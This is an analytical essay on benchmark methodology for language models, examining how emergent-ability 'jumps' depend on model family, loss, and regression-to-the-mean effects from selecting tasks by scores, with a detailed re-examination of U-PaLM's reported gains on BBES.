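Wei and colleagues (2022) noted that the scale at which an ability appears is "not an immutable property of the ability". For example, 14 BIG-bench tasks emerged at PaLM 62B but not in the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models. These tasks include guessing a film from emojis, solving logic grid puzzles and answering questions in Persian. PaLM's training data probably helped with the Persian questions, but PaLM 8B couldn't answer them, so size mattered too.

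None of the 14 tasks is in BBES, because PaLM's scores on them had already risen at 62 billion parameters. Someone choosing tasks from GPT-3's curves would have found all 14 flat.

On a BIG-bench test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3's score jumped at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA's at 68 billion. The 29-billion-parameter LaMDA model scored close to zero, even though its training compute was practically the same as that of GPT-3 13B, about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs.

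How a task was written can also favour one model family over another. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, using questions selected because GPT-3 models tended to get them wrong. GPT-3 then stayed at chance at every size, while Gopher rose more than 20 points above chance at 280 billion parameters. GPT-3's flat curve is partly a result of this selection.

Small differences between families can move a jump a long way. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) works this out for a task whose loss falls smoothly towards a floor, $L(x) = L^{\infty} + Cx^{-\alpha}$, where $x$ is scale and $C$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants. If the ability appears once the loss drops to some value $\varepsilon$ above the floor, the required scale is

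$$x = \left(\frac{C}{\varepsilon - L^{\infty}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Suppose better data lowers $C$ by 20%. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the required scale falls to about half. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it falls to about a ninth, which is roughly the size ratio between PaLM 62B and PaLM 540B. When loss improves slowly with scale, the position of a jump is very sensitive to anything else that lowers the loss. This may be why U-PaLM's small amount of extra training could make some scores rise at a smaller size.

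Differences between model families misled people about Word in Context. OpenAI's researchers suspected that GPT-3's left-to-right design kept its curve flat, but the compute figures given by Wei and colleagues suggest that it may simply have had too little training compute. GPT-3 stopped at $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs and Chinchilla at $5.6 \times 10^{23}$. PaLM 62B used $2.9 \times 10^{23}$, and PaLM 540B used $2.5 \times 10^{24}$. All three families could have had roughly the same threshold, with only PaLM 540B using enough compute to cross it.

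GPT-3 had scored about 55% on the practice questions for this test when the prompt contained several solved examples. According to Wei and colleagues, that result didn't seem to depend on scale, and it disappeared on the official test questions. Someone choosing tasks who saw only the practice score might have labeled this one differently.

The order in which models learn tasks may be more stable than the scale at which they learn them. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracked when nine models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, learned a set of simple tasks during training. The order was consistent across families, and models learned combined tasks after their component tasks. A jump's position therefore seems to depend partly on the task.

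*Coupled Scaling* urges caution about that evidence. Some of the order may follow from how the tasks are built, since a model that can do a combined task can usually do its parts. Two unrelated tasks can swap places in that order if a change in data or design alters $C$, $\alpha$ or the floor for one of them.

Task labels from a fourth model family, Meta's OPT, also show how much the choice of models matters. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* used formulas to pick steady tasks and jump tasks from OPT results, and the researchers checked the picks by eye. Ten of the 18 tasks have the same label in the list by Wei and colleagues.

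| Shape in OPT | Same shape in Wei's list | Opposite shape | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady (12 tasks) | 7 | 3: figure of speech detection, misconceptions, strange stories | 2 |
| Jump (6 tasks) | 3 | 2: implicatures, human organs senses | 1, with too few questions to judge |

These were meant to be clear examples, so borderline cases can't easily explain the five reversals. The reversals could come from differences in prompts, chance variation in single runs, or differences between the model families.

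### Plotting against loss instead of size

If model families reach the same loss at different sizes, plotting scores against loss might make their curves overlap. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* tested this within the OPT family, using training checkpoints from six models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. When average accuracy on 74 BIG-bench tasks was plotted against perplexity, the curves for the different sizes largely overlapped, so small and large models with the same perplexity did about equally well. When accuracy was plotted against the number of training tokens, the larger models were ahead throughout.

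On the six OPT jump tasks, scores jumped between finished models of different sizes but rose fairly smoothly over the course of training, though with a lot of fluctuation. Some of the apparent suddenness therefore came from looking only at finished models.

Plotting scores against loss doesn't remove every jump. Wei and colleagues plotted MMLU scores for Gopher and Chinchilla against perplexity on Wikipedia text, and the curves looked much as they did against compute. This is expected when perplexity and compute rank the models in nearly the same order. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) treats both an artefact of the metric and a real break at a certain level of loss as possible explanations for such jumps.

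All the OPT models had the same training data, which is probably why their curves lined up well. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on the same link between loss and ability but limits it to models with the same pretraining data. When the data differ, how the models compare at a given loss also depends on the text used to measure it. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on questions about a conversation. The RedPajama models did better at a given loss when it was measured on C4, but the C4 models did better when it was measured on computer code. Plotting against loss therefore can't show whether a jump in PaLM and a flat line in GPT-3 come from the same underlying curve.

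### How common jumps are

The share of tasks that jump depends heavily on who counts them and which models they use. Wei and colleagues found that 32% of BIG-bench tasks jump, but they pooled results from several model families. Only 12% of the tasks first emerged at PaLM 540B, though more may have jumped at that size in PaLM's own curves.

The 46 tasks that Lourie and colleagues re-examined, which include many well-known benchmarks, are a useful comparison because nobody had chosen them for their jumps. Of these tasks, 39% scaled predictably. The other 61% didn't necessarily jump, since most of the irregular groups, such as the noisy and inverse ones, don't resemble jump tasks. The sample is also small. If the 46 tasks were a random draw from a larger pool, the predictable share of that pool could be anywhere from about 26% to 54%.

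The figure also depends on the setup. In the two studies that Lourie and colleagues compared, the curves differed for MMLU as well as for CommonsenseQA and BoolQ. MMLU scores rose in both studies, but the curves had very different shapes and amounts of noise. The second study's models ranged from 20 million to 1 billion parameters, so its curves, whether steady or flat, are weak evidence about models the size of PaLM.

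One irregular curve, for the social reasoning test SIQA, came from wrong reference answers in the software used in the first study. Lourie and colleagues therefore left SIQA out of their comparison. An error like this could make a task look flat in one study and normal in another.

Scaling looks more predictable in closely controlled experiments. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that accuracy in such experiments often follows a simple power law in training compute, though forecasts of task scores have generally been much noisier. The 39% is therefore best read as the share of tasks that scaled predictably under one set of common research practices, and better tuning or cleaner tests might raise it.

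## How choosing tasks by their scores distorts the scores

When someone picks tasks because their scores are flat in small models and jump in large ones, some tasks qualify partly by luck. A second measurement is unlikely to repeat all of that luck, so the pattern tends to look weaker, an effect called regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who noticed that tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves. The effect arises whenever people measure something with random error and then select the extreme results. The paper adds that people easily mistake it for the effect of a programme. If a clinic enrols people on days when their blood pressure is unusually high, most of them will improve whatever the clinic does.

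Psychologists have faced a problem much like the one with jump tasks. To study unconscious perception, some select participants who scored at chance on a test of awareness, then look at how those participants did on another test. *Regressive research* shows why the second score will usually be closer to average. In its illustration, the lowest quarter on one measure averaged 1.28 standard deviations below the mean on that measure, but only 0.35 below the mean on the other.

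### Two hundred tasks and no jumps

A hypothetical selector has 200 tasks, each with 100 two-option questions. On every task, true accuracy is 55% for a small model, 60% for a medium one and 65% for a large one, so it rises steadily without a jump. The selector doesn't know this and keeps the tasks on which the small and medium models each score 57% or less and the large model scores 65% or more.

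With 100 questions, the standard error of each score is about 5 points. If the errors follow a normal curve and are independent, each model meets its condition this often:

| Model | True accuracy | Condition | Tasks that meet it | Average score on the selected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 55% | 57% or less | 66% | 52% |
| Middle | 60% | 57% or less | 27% | 54% |
| Large | 65% | 65% or more | 50% | 69% |

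All three conditions hold for 0.66 × 0.27 × 0.50, or about 9% of the tasks, which is 18 out of 200. (The normal curve ignores the fact that scores come in whole questions. An exact calculation gives about 23 tasks and nearly the same averages.)

The last column comes from a standard formula. If scores have a mean of $\mu$ and a standard error of $s$, those at or below a cut-off $c$ average

$$\mu - s\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{c-\mu}{s}$$

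where $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the normal curve at $z$ and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the curve below it. For the middle model, $z$ is −0.61, so the average is 60 − 4.9 × 0.331/0.270, or 54.

On the selected tasks, the step from the middle model to the large one looks like 15 points, although it is really 5. If the selector tests the same three models on new questions, their scores return to 55, 60 and 65%. The middle model seems to have gained 6 points, although it hasn't changed. After correction for chance, its score has risen from 8 to 20, which someone could report as an improvement of 150%.

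Averaging over the 18 tasks doesn't cancel the errors that got them selected, because those errors are all in the same direction. It also makes the errors easier to mistake for a real gain. An ordinary significance test would put the uncertainty of the average gain at about 1.6 points, so a gain of 6 would look far too large to be luck.

Real pools contain some tasks that do jump. Suppose 20 of the 200 tasks go from 50% at the first two sizes to 80% at the third, and the other 180 rise steadily as before. About 17 of the jumping tasks would pass, along with 16 of the steady ones, so nearly half the suite would be steady tasks selected by mistake. On new questions, the middle model's average score would rise by about 3 points, almost entirely because of the steady tasks. Scores on the jumping tasks would barely change, because those tasks pass the cut-offs without much help from luck.

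How far a score falls back depends on how much of the spread between tasks is real. If both the true values and the errors follow normal curves, the best guess at the true value is

$$\text{average} + \rho\,(\text{observed} - \text{average}), \qquad \rho = \frac{\text{real variance}}{\text{real variance} + \text{error variance}}$$

In the first example, the tasks don't differ at all, so $\rho$ is zero and the scores fall all the way back to the average. Suppose instead that the true steps from the middle model to the large one average 5 points, with a standard deviation of 10. If we observe a step of 30 points, we would then estimate the true step at about 22 points on 100-question tests and about 29 on 1,000-question tests.

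### Which way each comparison leans

The bias can make a new model look better or worse than it is, depending on which old model it is compared with and why the tasks were chosen.

| Baseline | Reason for choosing the tasks | Error in the baseline | Apparent gain of a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small or middle model | Its scores were flat | Too low | Too large |
| Large model | Its score had jumped | Too high | Too small |
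| Large model | Its score was still near random | Too low | Too large |

Requiring flat scores from small models favors tasks on which those models scored low by chance over tasks on which they scored high by chance. Any new small model is then compared with a baseline that is too low.

Requiring a high score from the large model has the opposite effect and can hide real progress. In the first example, the old large model scores 69% on the selected tasks, but its true accuracy is 65%. A new model with a true accuracy of 68% would look slightly worse than the old one.

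If the selector kept a task because the large model scored near random on it, the large model's baseline is too low, like that of a small model. A suite that mixes tasks on which the large model jumped with tasks it still can't do therefore has some baselines that are too high and others that are too low. This makes the net effect on U-PaLM's reported gains on its selected suite hard to guess.

The measured jump is too large because the small models' scores are too low and the large model's is too high. But if you compare two new models whose scores played no part in the selection, luck in the old scores doesn't favour either of them.

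Real scores show a similar pattern. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) followed individual questions from one model version to the next. Accuracy mostly rose on questions where it had been low and mostly fell on those where it had been high. Regression to the mean doesn't fully explain the changes, because they also differed by subject. For the Llama pair, accuracy fell in physics and rose in law, while the Qwen pair showed the reverse.

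### When the effect is small

Longer tests help, mainly by keeping false jumps out. The table repeats the first example, with no real jumps, for tests of different lengths.

| Questions per task | Tasks selected out of 200 | Middle model's score | Large model's score | Middle model's false gain on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 54% | 69% | 6.0 points |
| 400 | 9 | 56% | 67% | 4.2 points |
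| 1,000 | 2 | 56% | 66% | 3.6 points |

Scores on the tasks that pass still regress quite a lot. The middle model's true accuracy is 60% and the rule requires a score of 57% or less, so a task can pass only if the model scores at least 3 points below its true accuracy.

Adding questions to a test can't remove luck in training. In the earlier example, where each run scores either 80 or 0, the middle-sized model succeeded 40% of the time. A developer who trains that model once and keeps only the tasks it failed will record a baseline of 0. If the developer trains the same model again from scratch with a new seed, the new run will average 32 on those tasks.

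Models usually answer the same questions, which reduces the problem in two ways. First, if a test happens to contain easy questions, all the models score higher on it. A false jump appears when the middle model scores too low by chance and the large one scores too high, so shared errors produce fewer false jumps. Second, a new model that takes the same test shares some of the old model's error, and the shared part cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If the two models' errors have a correlation of $r$, the false gain shrinks to roughly $(1-r)$ times its original size. With a correlation of 0.5, a false gain of 6 points becomes 3. The scores themselves may still be wrong, because the shared error stays in both.

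For the same reason, running the old model again on the same questions is a poor check. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports a retest reliability of 99.1 out of 100 on MMLU, and 95.6 on TruthfulQA, for a GPT-5.3 model queried through its API. If a baseline was low because of an unlucky set of questions, a rerun would give almost the same score. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) warns against counting such reruns as independent evidence, and gives the example of a 30-question mathematics test that one index runs ten times. The repetition averages out luck in the model's sampled answers, but the index still depends on the same 30 questions.

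Some failures have little to do with luck. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 68 cases governed by rules with nested exceptions, and it got seven wrong. They ran each of the seven another ten times and got no right answers in 70 attempts. A month later, the model of the same name solved most of these cases, apparently because its developer had updated it without notice. Someone who had tested it only at the start and a month later could easily have mistaken the improvement for regression to the mean.

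The effect also shrinks if the new model starts from the old one's parameters and trains only a little further. The new model inherits most of what the old one had or hadn't learned, so luck in the old run affects both scores. This makes the comparison between the two models less distorted, but another run of the same size might not have had the same flat curve.

### TruthfulQA and the model it was written against

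Selecting questions that a model fails can lower its score even after luck averages out, because the questions may test weaknesses that other models don't share. One example is TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods and on which Gopher's score appeared to jump.

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions that some people would answer falsely and tested them on the largest GPT-3. They discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. Using what they had learned, they then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. People rated the models' answers from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The averages below for the filtered questions are calculated from the published averages for the full set and the unfiltered questions.

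| GPT-3 size | All 817 questions | 437 filtered | 380 unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 175 billion | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

The largest model scored half as well on the filtered questions as on the unfiltered ones, a much bigger gap than for any other size. The filter also changed the direction of the last step in size, from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters. The score fell on the full set but rose slightly on the unfiltered questions, though the rise is small enough to be chance.

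These scores came from new answers, not from the samples Lin and colleagues used for filtering, so bad luck in those samples doesn't fully explain the gap. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) also found that two later GPT-3 models did significantly better on the unfiltered part. Its researchers wanted to build a matching set of new questions for the whole benchmark but couldn't, because the version of GPT-3 used as the filter was no longer available.

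The filter doesn't explain Lin and colleagues' main finding, that larger models were generally less truthful. Even on the unfiltered questions, the smallest GPT-3 scored higher than the largest, partly because small models often gave true but uninformative answers. The GPT-Neo/J family, which wasn't used in the filtering, also got less truthful with size.

The filter also doesn't explain the jump that Wei and colleagues saw between the smaller Gopher models and the largest one, since all of them answered the same questions. The prompt explains more of the jump. *Scaling Language Models* gives these multiple-choice scores, for which chance is 22.6%.

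| Gopher size | Original format | Options shown, no solved examples | Options shown, ten solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 22.5% | 21.7% | 22.0% |
| 7.1 billion | 25.3% | 23.0% | 22.9% |
| 280 billion | 27.3% | 29.5% | 43.7% |

TruthfulQA's original prompt opens with a few answered trivia questions from outside the test and doesn't list the answer options. With that prompt, scores rise slowly. The large jump appears only when the prompt includes ten solved examples from the test itself, which may teach a large model to expect trick questions. Lin and colleagues designed the test for use without such examples and suspected that adding them would make models look more truthful than they are.

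*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that Chinchilla scored 43.6% without examples and 66.7% with ten. Without examples, Chinchilla scored 14 points higher than Gopher with nearly the same training compute, which is another reason not to read Gopher's score as the point where truthfulness appears.

### Easy questions that some model got wrong

*Humanity's First Exam*, a Google benchmark published in November 2026, is a collection of simple questions that AI models sometimes get wrong. To build it, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues asked five models each candidate question four times and kept the question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. They then wrote variants of each question, which had to pass a similar test with seven models. After several rounds of checking, they had 136 groups of four related questions.

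A rule like this selects many questions by chance. If each of the five models answers a question correctly 98% of the time, there is a one-in-three chance that at least one of the 20 answers will be wrong. Counting those wrong answers towards the final scores would have made the models look much less reliable than they are.

Kelly and colleagues collected new answers instead. They asked 18 models every question six times, and 16 of them had come out after the question writing ended. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They also estimated how often a model would get a whole group right, which means answering each of its four questions correctly four times. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure.

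If the 16 answers in a group were independent, the best model, with a single-try accuracy of 97.8%, would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it tended to miss repeatedly. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

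Four of the five models that had helped choose the original questions also took the final test, for reference. Their single-try scores ranged from 60.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 84.5% for GPT-5.5. If the questions had passed selection only by luck, these models would have got nearly all of them right the second time. The questions target these models' weaknesses, which puts them at a disadvantage, so the newest GPT model's 13-point lead over GPT-5.5 may overstate progress on simple questions in general.

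Kelly and colleagues' results still reflect some selection by score. When they cut each group from five questions to four, they dropped a faulty variant if there was one, and otherwise a redundant one that models found easy. They acknowledge that answers from some of the tested models influenced this choice, which could make the final scores slightly too low.

The human baseline is probably biased in the other direction, upward. Four people answered each original question, and the question was kept only if at least three of them were right. Individual accuracy was 80.3% on all 315 candidates and 90.8% on the 136 that were kept, but both figures come from the same answers that were used to select the questions. Even if people had an 80% chance of getting every candidate right, this rule alone would have raised their score on the kept questions to 87.5%. New volunteers would probably score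 somewhat below 90.8% on those questions.

### Wrong answer keys

Good models tend to fail a question every time if its answer key is wrong. Selecting questions that models fail therefore also selects faulty questions, and collecting new answers from the models doesn't fix them. Of the 251 groups that passed the human test for Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues removed 115 after an audit for problems such as ambiguous wording, unfaithful variants and wrong reference answers.

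Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, has the same weakness. Its organisers rejected any question that a leading model could answer, which is why the first scores were so low (University of Sydney, 2026). *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of the exam's physics questions and found 16 with incorrect or physically impossible reference answers.

In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, all twelve models missed the same 107 questions. One question referred to a missing figure, and on another, every model chose the same answer, which differed from the one in the key. No independent clinician checked these questions, so the study recommends reviewing them but doesn't call them errors.

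A suite that keeps tasks because even the largest model scores near random on them can end up with wrong answer keys in the same way. If someone later corrects a task's key, the task will seem to jump.

### A correct score with a narrow meaning

Held-out checks measure the chosen tasks again on new questions, which removes the luck in the original scores. For example, *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) used one set of answers to choose its benchmarks and excluded those answers from its main analysis. But even a perfectly measured gain on selected tasks applies only to those tasks.

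Suppose 20 tasks out of 200 really jump, and a new training method raises the middle model's accuracy on each of them by 10 points. If accuracy on the other 180 tasks doesn't change, the average over the pool rises by 1 point. If accuracy falls by 2 points on each of those 180, the average falls by 0.8 points. A suite of only the 20 jump tasks would correctly show a 10-point gain in both cases.

Kelly and colleagues describe Humanity's First Exam as a set of tasks chosen to expose blind spots, not a fair sample of everyday questions. A model that fails 3% of it may fail far fewer than 3% of the simple questions people ask. Lin and colleagues caution that a high score on TruthfulQA wouldn't show that a model is truthful in a specialised field.

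## U-PaLM's reported gains on its selected suite

Google built BBES to evaluate U-PaLM, which beat PaLM on 19 of the suite's 21 tasks. The improvement at 540 billion parameters is probably real, because U-PaLM also did better on tests chosen without regard to PaLM's scaling curves. The evidence is weaker for the more striking claim that abilities PaLM showed only at 540 billion parameters appeared in U-PaLM at 62 or even 8 billion.

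### What Google changed

PaLM was trained to predict each token from the ones before it. To make U-PaLM, Tay and colleagues trained the finished PaLM models a little further on the same text, with different exercises. Half of the exercises involved writing the rest of a passage from its start. A quarter involved filling in short gaps, which averaged three tokens and made up about 15% of the text. In the remaining quarter, the gaps were much longer or covered up to half the text.

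U-PaLM also handles prompts differently from PaLM. When PaLM processes a token, it can use only earlier tokens. U-PaLM can also use later tokens in the prompt, although it still generates its answer from left to right.

At 540 billion parameters, the extra training used about 1.3 billion tokens, compared with 780 billion in PaLM's original training. It took five days on 512 of Google's chips and added about 0.16% to the compute. For the 62-billion-parameter model, the increase was about 1%, from 295.7 to 298.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs by the paper's figures.

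### The scores

The table gives both models' scores at 540 billion parameters, with the largest gains first. The question counts come from the BIG-bench listing in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. For each task, the listing gives the total number of questions and the number in the validation set, which is about a fifth of the total, or 16 on the smallest tasks.

| Task | Questions (validation part) | PaLM (%) | U-PaLM (%) | Gain (points) | Margin of error |
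|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| snarks | 181 (36) | 69.1 | 86.1 | 17.0 | ±13 |
| navigate | 1,000 (200) | 55.3 | 67.0 | 11.7 | ±7 |
| hyperbaton | 50,000 (10,000) | 54.2 | 59.9 | 5.7 | ±1 |
| geometric_shapes | 359 (71) | 44.0 | 49.3 | 5.3 | ±13 |
| question_selection | 1,582 (316) | 54.8 | 59.8 | 5.0 | ±6 |
| physics_questions | 54 (16) | 7.6 | 12.5 | 4.9 | – |
| strategyqa | 2,289 (457) | 73.9 | 78.3 | 4.4 | ±4 |
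| movie_dialog_same_or_different | 50,000 (10,000) | 64.8 | 68.8 | 4.0 | ±1 |
| unit_interpretation | 100 (20) | 47.0 | 51.0 | 4.0 | – |
| vitaminc_fact_verification | 54,668 (10,933) | 70.2 | 73.9 | 3.7 | ±1 |
| causal_judgment | 190 (38) | 65.3 | 68.4 | 3.1 | ±16 |
| timedial | 2,550 (510) | 78.3 | 81.2 | 2.9 | ±4 |
| language_identification | 10,000 (2,000) | 36.0 | 38.9 | 2.9 | ±2 |
| understanding_fables | 189 (37) | 75.7 | 78.4 | 2.7 | ±15 |
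| crass_ai | 44 (16) | 97.7 | 100 | 2.3 | – |
| international_phonetic_alphabet_nli | 126 (25) | 65.9 | 68.0 | 2.1 | – |
| logical_fallacy_detection | 2,800 (560) | 80.3 | 81.4 | 1.1 | ±4 |
| analogical_similarity | 323 (64) | 36.5 | 37.5 | 1.0 | ±13 |
| identify_odd_metaphor | 47 (16) | 87.2 | 87.5 | 0.3 | – |
| english_proverbs | 34 (16) | 91.2 | 87.5 | −3.7 | – |
| logical_sequence | 39 (16) | 92.3 | 86.5 | −5.8 | – |

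Tay and colleagues report that the average score rose from 64.3% for PaLM to 67.7% for U-PaLM, a gain of 3.4 points. Averaging the individual task scores gives a gain of 3.6 points, because PaLM's average comes to 64.2%. Two tasks, snarks and navigate, account for about 38% of the total gain, and without them the average gain drops to 2.4 points. The median gain is 3.1 points, so a typical task improved, but by much less than those two.

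The largest relative gain on the suite is 64.5%, on physics_questions, but this is only 4.9 points, less than a third of the gain on snarks. If the test had 54 questions, 4.9 points would be between two and three questions.

Correcting for chance makes the gains on two-option tasks look larger. Kearns lists snarks as having two options per question, the same number as navigate and hyperbaton.

| Task | Raw score (%) | Chance-corrected score (×100) |
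|---|---|---|
| navigate | 55.3 → 67.0 | 10.6 → 34.0 |
| hyperbaton | 54.2 → 59.9 | 8.4 → 19.8 |
| snarks | 69.1 → 86.1 | 38.2 → 72.2 |

On navigate, the corrected score more than triples, but U-PaLM is still only a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score, and on hyperbaton it is a fifth of the way. *Scaling Language Models* reports scores between 46% and 52% on these three tasks for all six sizes of Gopher, so those models apparently did no better than guessing.

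### Two models, two sets of questions

Tay and colleagues give no error bars or question counts for these scores. Some counts can be worked out from the percentages, and they suggest that PaLM was tested on all the questions while U-PaLM was tested on only the validation part.

U-PaLM's scores on six tasks appear to come from each task's validation part rather than the full set. On snarks, PaLM's 69.1% matches 125 right out of the full set's 181 questions. U-PaLM's 86.1% isn't possible with 181 questions, since 155 right would be 85.6% and 156 would be 86.2%, but it matches 31 right out of the 36 validation questions. U-PaLM's scores on understanding_fables, international_phonetic_alphabet_nli, identify_odd_metaphor, english_proverbs and physics_questions are also impossible on the full set but possible on the validation part. A score picked at random would match a validation part that small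 less than 4% of the time, so six matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

A few scores don't fit this explanation, so it may be incomplete. U-PaLM's 51% on unit_interpretation is possible with 100 questions but not with 20, its score on logical_sequence matches neither count, and PaLM's 7.6% on physics_questions doesn't match 54 questions. Still, U-PaLM's evaluation on the small tasks probably used far fewer questions than the tasks contain.

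The table's margins of error rest on the assumption that this is what happened. They are approximate 95% margins for chance variation in the questions, and the table omits them for validation parts of 25 questions or fewer, where the usual formula is unreliable. The gain is larger than its margin on seven tasks: snarks, navigate, hyperbaton, strategyqa, movie_dialog_same_or_different, vitaminc_fact_verification and language_identification. The gain on snarks could plausibly be from 4 to 30 points.

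On the smallest tasks, the gains and losses depend on single questions. PaLM missed one crass_ai question out of 44, and U-PaLM missed none, probably out of 16. On english_proverbs, U-PaLM seems to have got 14 of 16 right, and one more right answer would have put it ahead of PaLM. Scores on this task are also unstable. Gopher's went from 33% to 21% and then to 39% from one model size to the next.

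Chance variation in question difficulty cancels out of a comparison between two models only when both answer the same questions. If U-PaLM answered only a fifth of the questions PaLM did, most of that variation remains.

The average is more reliable than most of the individual gains. Under the same assumptions, its margin of error is a little under 3 points, so the true average gain on these tasks is probably between 1 and 6 points. If each task were a coin toss between the two models, U-PaLM would win at least 19 of the 21 about once in 9,000 tries. Neither calculation accounts for how the tasks were chosen.

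### Tests that nobody chose by PaLM's curves

The same paper reports U-PaLM's results on many other tests, which give some idea of how much the choice of tasks mattered.

| Test | PaLM 540B (%) | U-PaLM 540B (%) | Gain (points) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBES (21 tasks) | 64.2 | 67.7 | 3.6 | 5.5% |
| Standard language tasks (26) | 68.6 | 71.4 | 2.7 | 4.0% |
| MMLU | 69.3 | 70.7 | 1.4 | 2.0% |
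| Commonsense (4 tests) | 83.7 | 84.9 | 1.2 | 1.4% |
| Question answering and reading (5 tests) | 58.7 | 60.1 | 1.4 | 2.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54.9 | 58.5 | 3.6 | 6.6% |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 45.9 | 49.9 | 4.0 | 8.7% |
| BBH | 44.8 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 10.7% |

The figures in the first two rows are recalculated from the scores for each task, with gains taken before rounding. For the 26 standard tasks, the paper reports averages about 2 points lower than its own task scores give, but a similar gain of 2.9 points. On the last three tests, the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

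The 26 standard tasks are the best comparison, because Tay and colleagues took them from the suite used for GPT-3. U-PaLM did better on 21 of them. The average gain of 2.7 points is about three quarters of the gain on BBES, but the median gain is only 1.4 or 1.5 points, about half the BBES figure. CB and the third round of ANLI, which both test whether a model can tell if one text follows from another, account for 41% of the total gain. CB's gain of 17.8 points deserves some caution, because PaLM's score on it went from 57.1% to 48.2% and then 51.8% during training.

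BBH shows the largest gain, but it is a weak check on BBES because it is also a selection of hard BIG-bench tasks and shares navigate and snarks with BBES. GSM8K and MGSM are more informative because nobody picked them for the shape of PaLM's curves. Scores on them still rose by about as many points as on BBES.

### Where the gain at 540 billion parameters comes from

Choosing tasks by PaLM's scores can't account for much of this gain. On tasks that entered BBES because PaLM 540B's score had jumped, any luck in the selection made PaLM's score too high and so made U-PaLM's gain look smaller. Both of U-PaLM's losses fit this pattern. They were on english_proverbs and logical_sequence, small tasks on which PaLM had scored above 90%. A lucky PaLM score would produce such losses even if U-PaLM were just as good.

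The selection bias favours U-PaLM on tasks that were included because PaLM 540B still scored near random. Navigate and hyperbaton were probably included for this reason, but the possible effect on both is small. PaLM's score on 1,000 navigate questions has a standard error of 1.6 points, so an unlucky set of questions might explain about 3 points of U-PaLM's 11.7-point gain. Hyperbaton has 50,000 questions, so the effect there is negligible. Bad luck in PaLM's original training run is also unlikely to explain the gains, because U-PaLM started from the parameters that run produced.

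Room for improvement explains part of the difference in gains. U-PaLM scored an average of 1.2 points lower than PaLM on the five BBES tasks where PaLM scored above 80%. It scored about 5 points higher on average both on the eight tasks where PaLM scored between 60% and 80% and on the eight where PaLM scored below 60%. But PaLM's average score was lower on the question-answering and reading tests than on BBES, and U-PaLM gained less than half as much on them. Tay and colleagues expected smaller gains on tasks that rely on knowledge, because U-PaLM's additional training used no new text.

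The strongest evidence that the new training helped comes from comparisons with earlier versions of PaLM. Tay and colleagues scored PaLM on the 26 standard tasks at three points in its training. Between 329 billion and 780 billion tokens, ordinary training raised its average score by 2.7 points. U-PaLM's extra training raised it by another 2.7 points with only 1.3 billion tokens, so more text alone can't explain the gain. Tay and colleagues also applied the extra training to the two earlier versions of PaLM, and the average rose both times.

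It is less clear which part of the change produced the gains. For navigate and geometric_shapes, Tay and colleagues propose that U-PaLM benefits from processing the prompt in both directions. Navigate gives walking directions, while geometric_shapes gives drawing commands and asks what shape they make. In both, a single step means little without the others, and PaLM can't use later steps when it processes an early one. Tay and colleagues report that even the 8-billion-parameter U-PaLM beat PaLM 540B on both tasks, which would be hard to explain by room for improvement or a slightly unlucky PaLM score.

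Elsewhere, the evidence that two-way reading helps is mixed. The large gains on CB and ANLI fit the idea, since those tests require comparing two texts. But on four tests that involve reading a passage, U-PaLM's results ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 2.2, while it gained 7 and 9 points on two sets of science questions. OpenAI's researchers had blamed GPT-3's failure on Word in Context on its left-to-right design, yet U-PaLM, which can read both ways, improved only modestly on that test, scoring 62.2% to PaLM's 59.1%. Two-way reading may have helped little because U-PaLM had so little practice with it. The gain on Snarks, the largest in BBES, has no proposed explanation, and Tay and colleagues only note it as an exception among the commonsense tasks.

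### The claims about smaller models

Selection bias matters more for the claim that some abilities appear at a smaller size in U-PaLM than in PaLM. Tasks qualified for the suite partly because PaLM's scores were flat at 8 and 62 billion parameters, so the baseline for U-PaLM's smaller models is probably too low. The abstract of the version Tay and colleagues published in 2023 still includes the claim.

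"Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute" lists crass_ai, vitaminc_fact_verification and identify_odd_metaphor as tasks on which scores rise sharply at 62 billion parameters in U-PaLM, instead of at 540 billion in PaLM. Two of these tasks have very few questions. If the smaller U-PaLM models also answered only 16 questions, each question is worth more than 6 points, and a model with a true accuracy of 50% could easily score 38% or 62%. Gopher's score on crass_ai rose with each increase in model size across six sizes, from 18% to 57%, so PaLM's flat curve may not be typical of the task.

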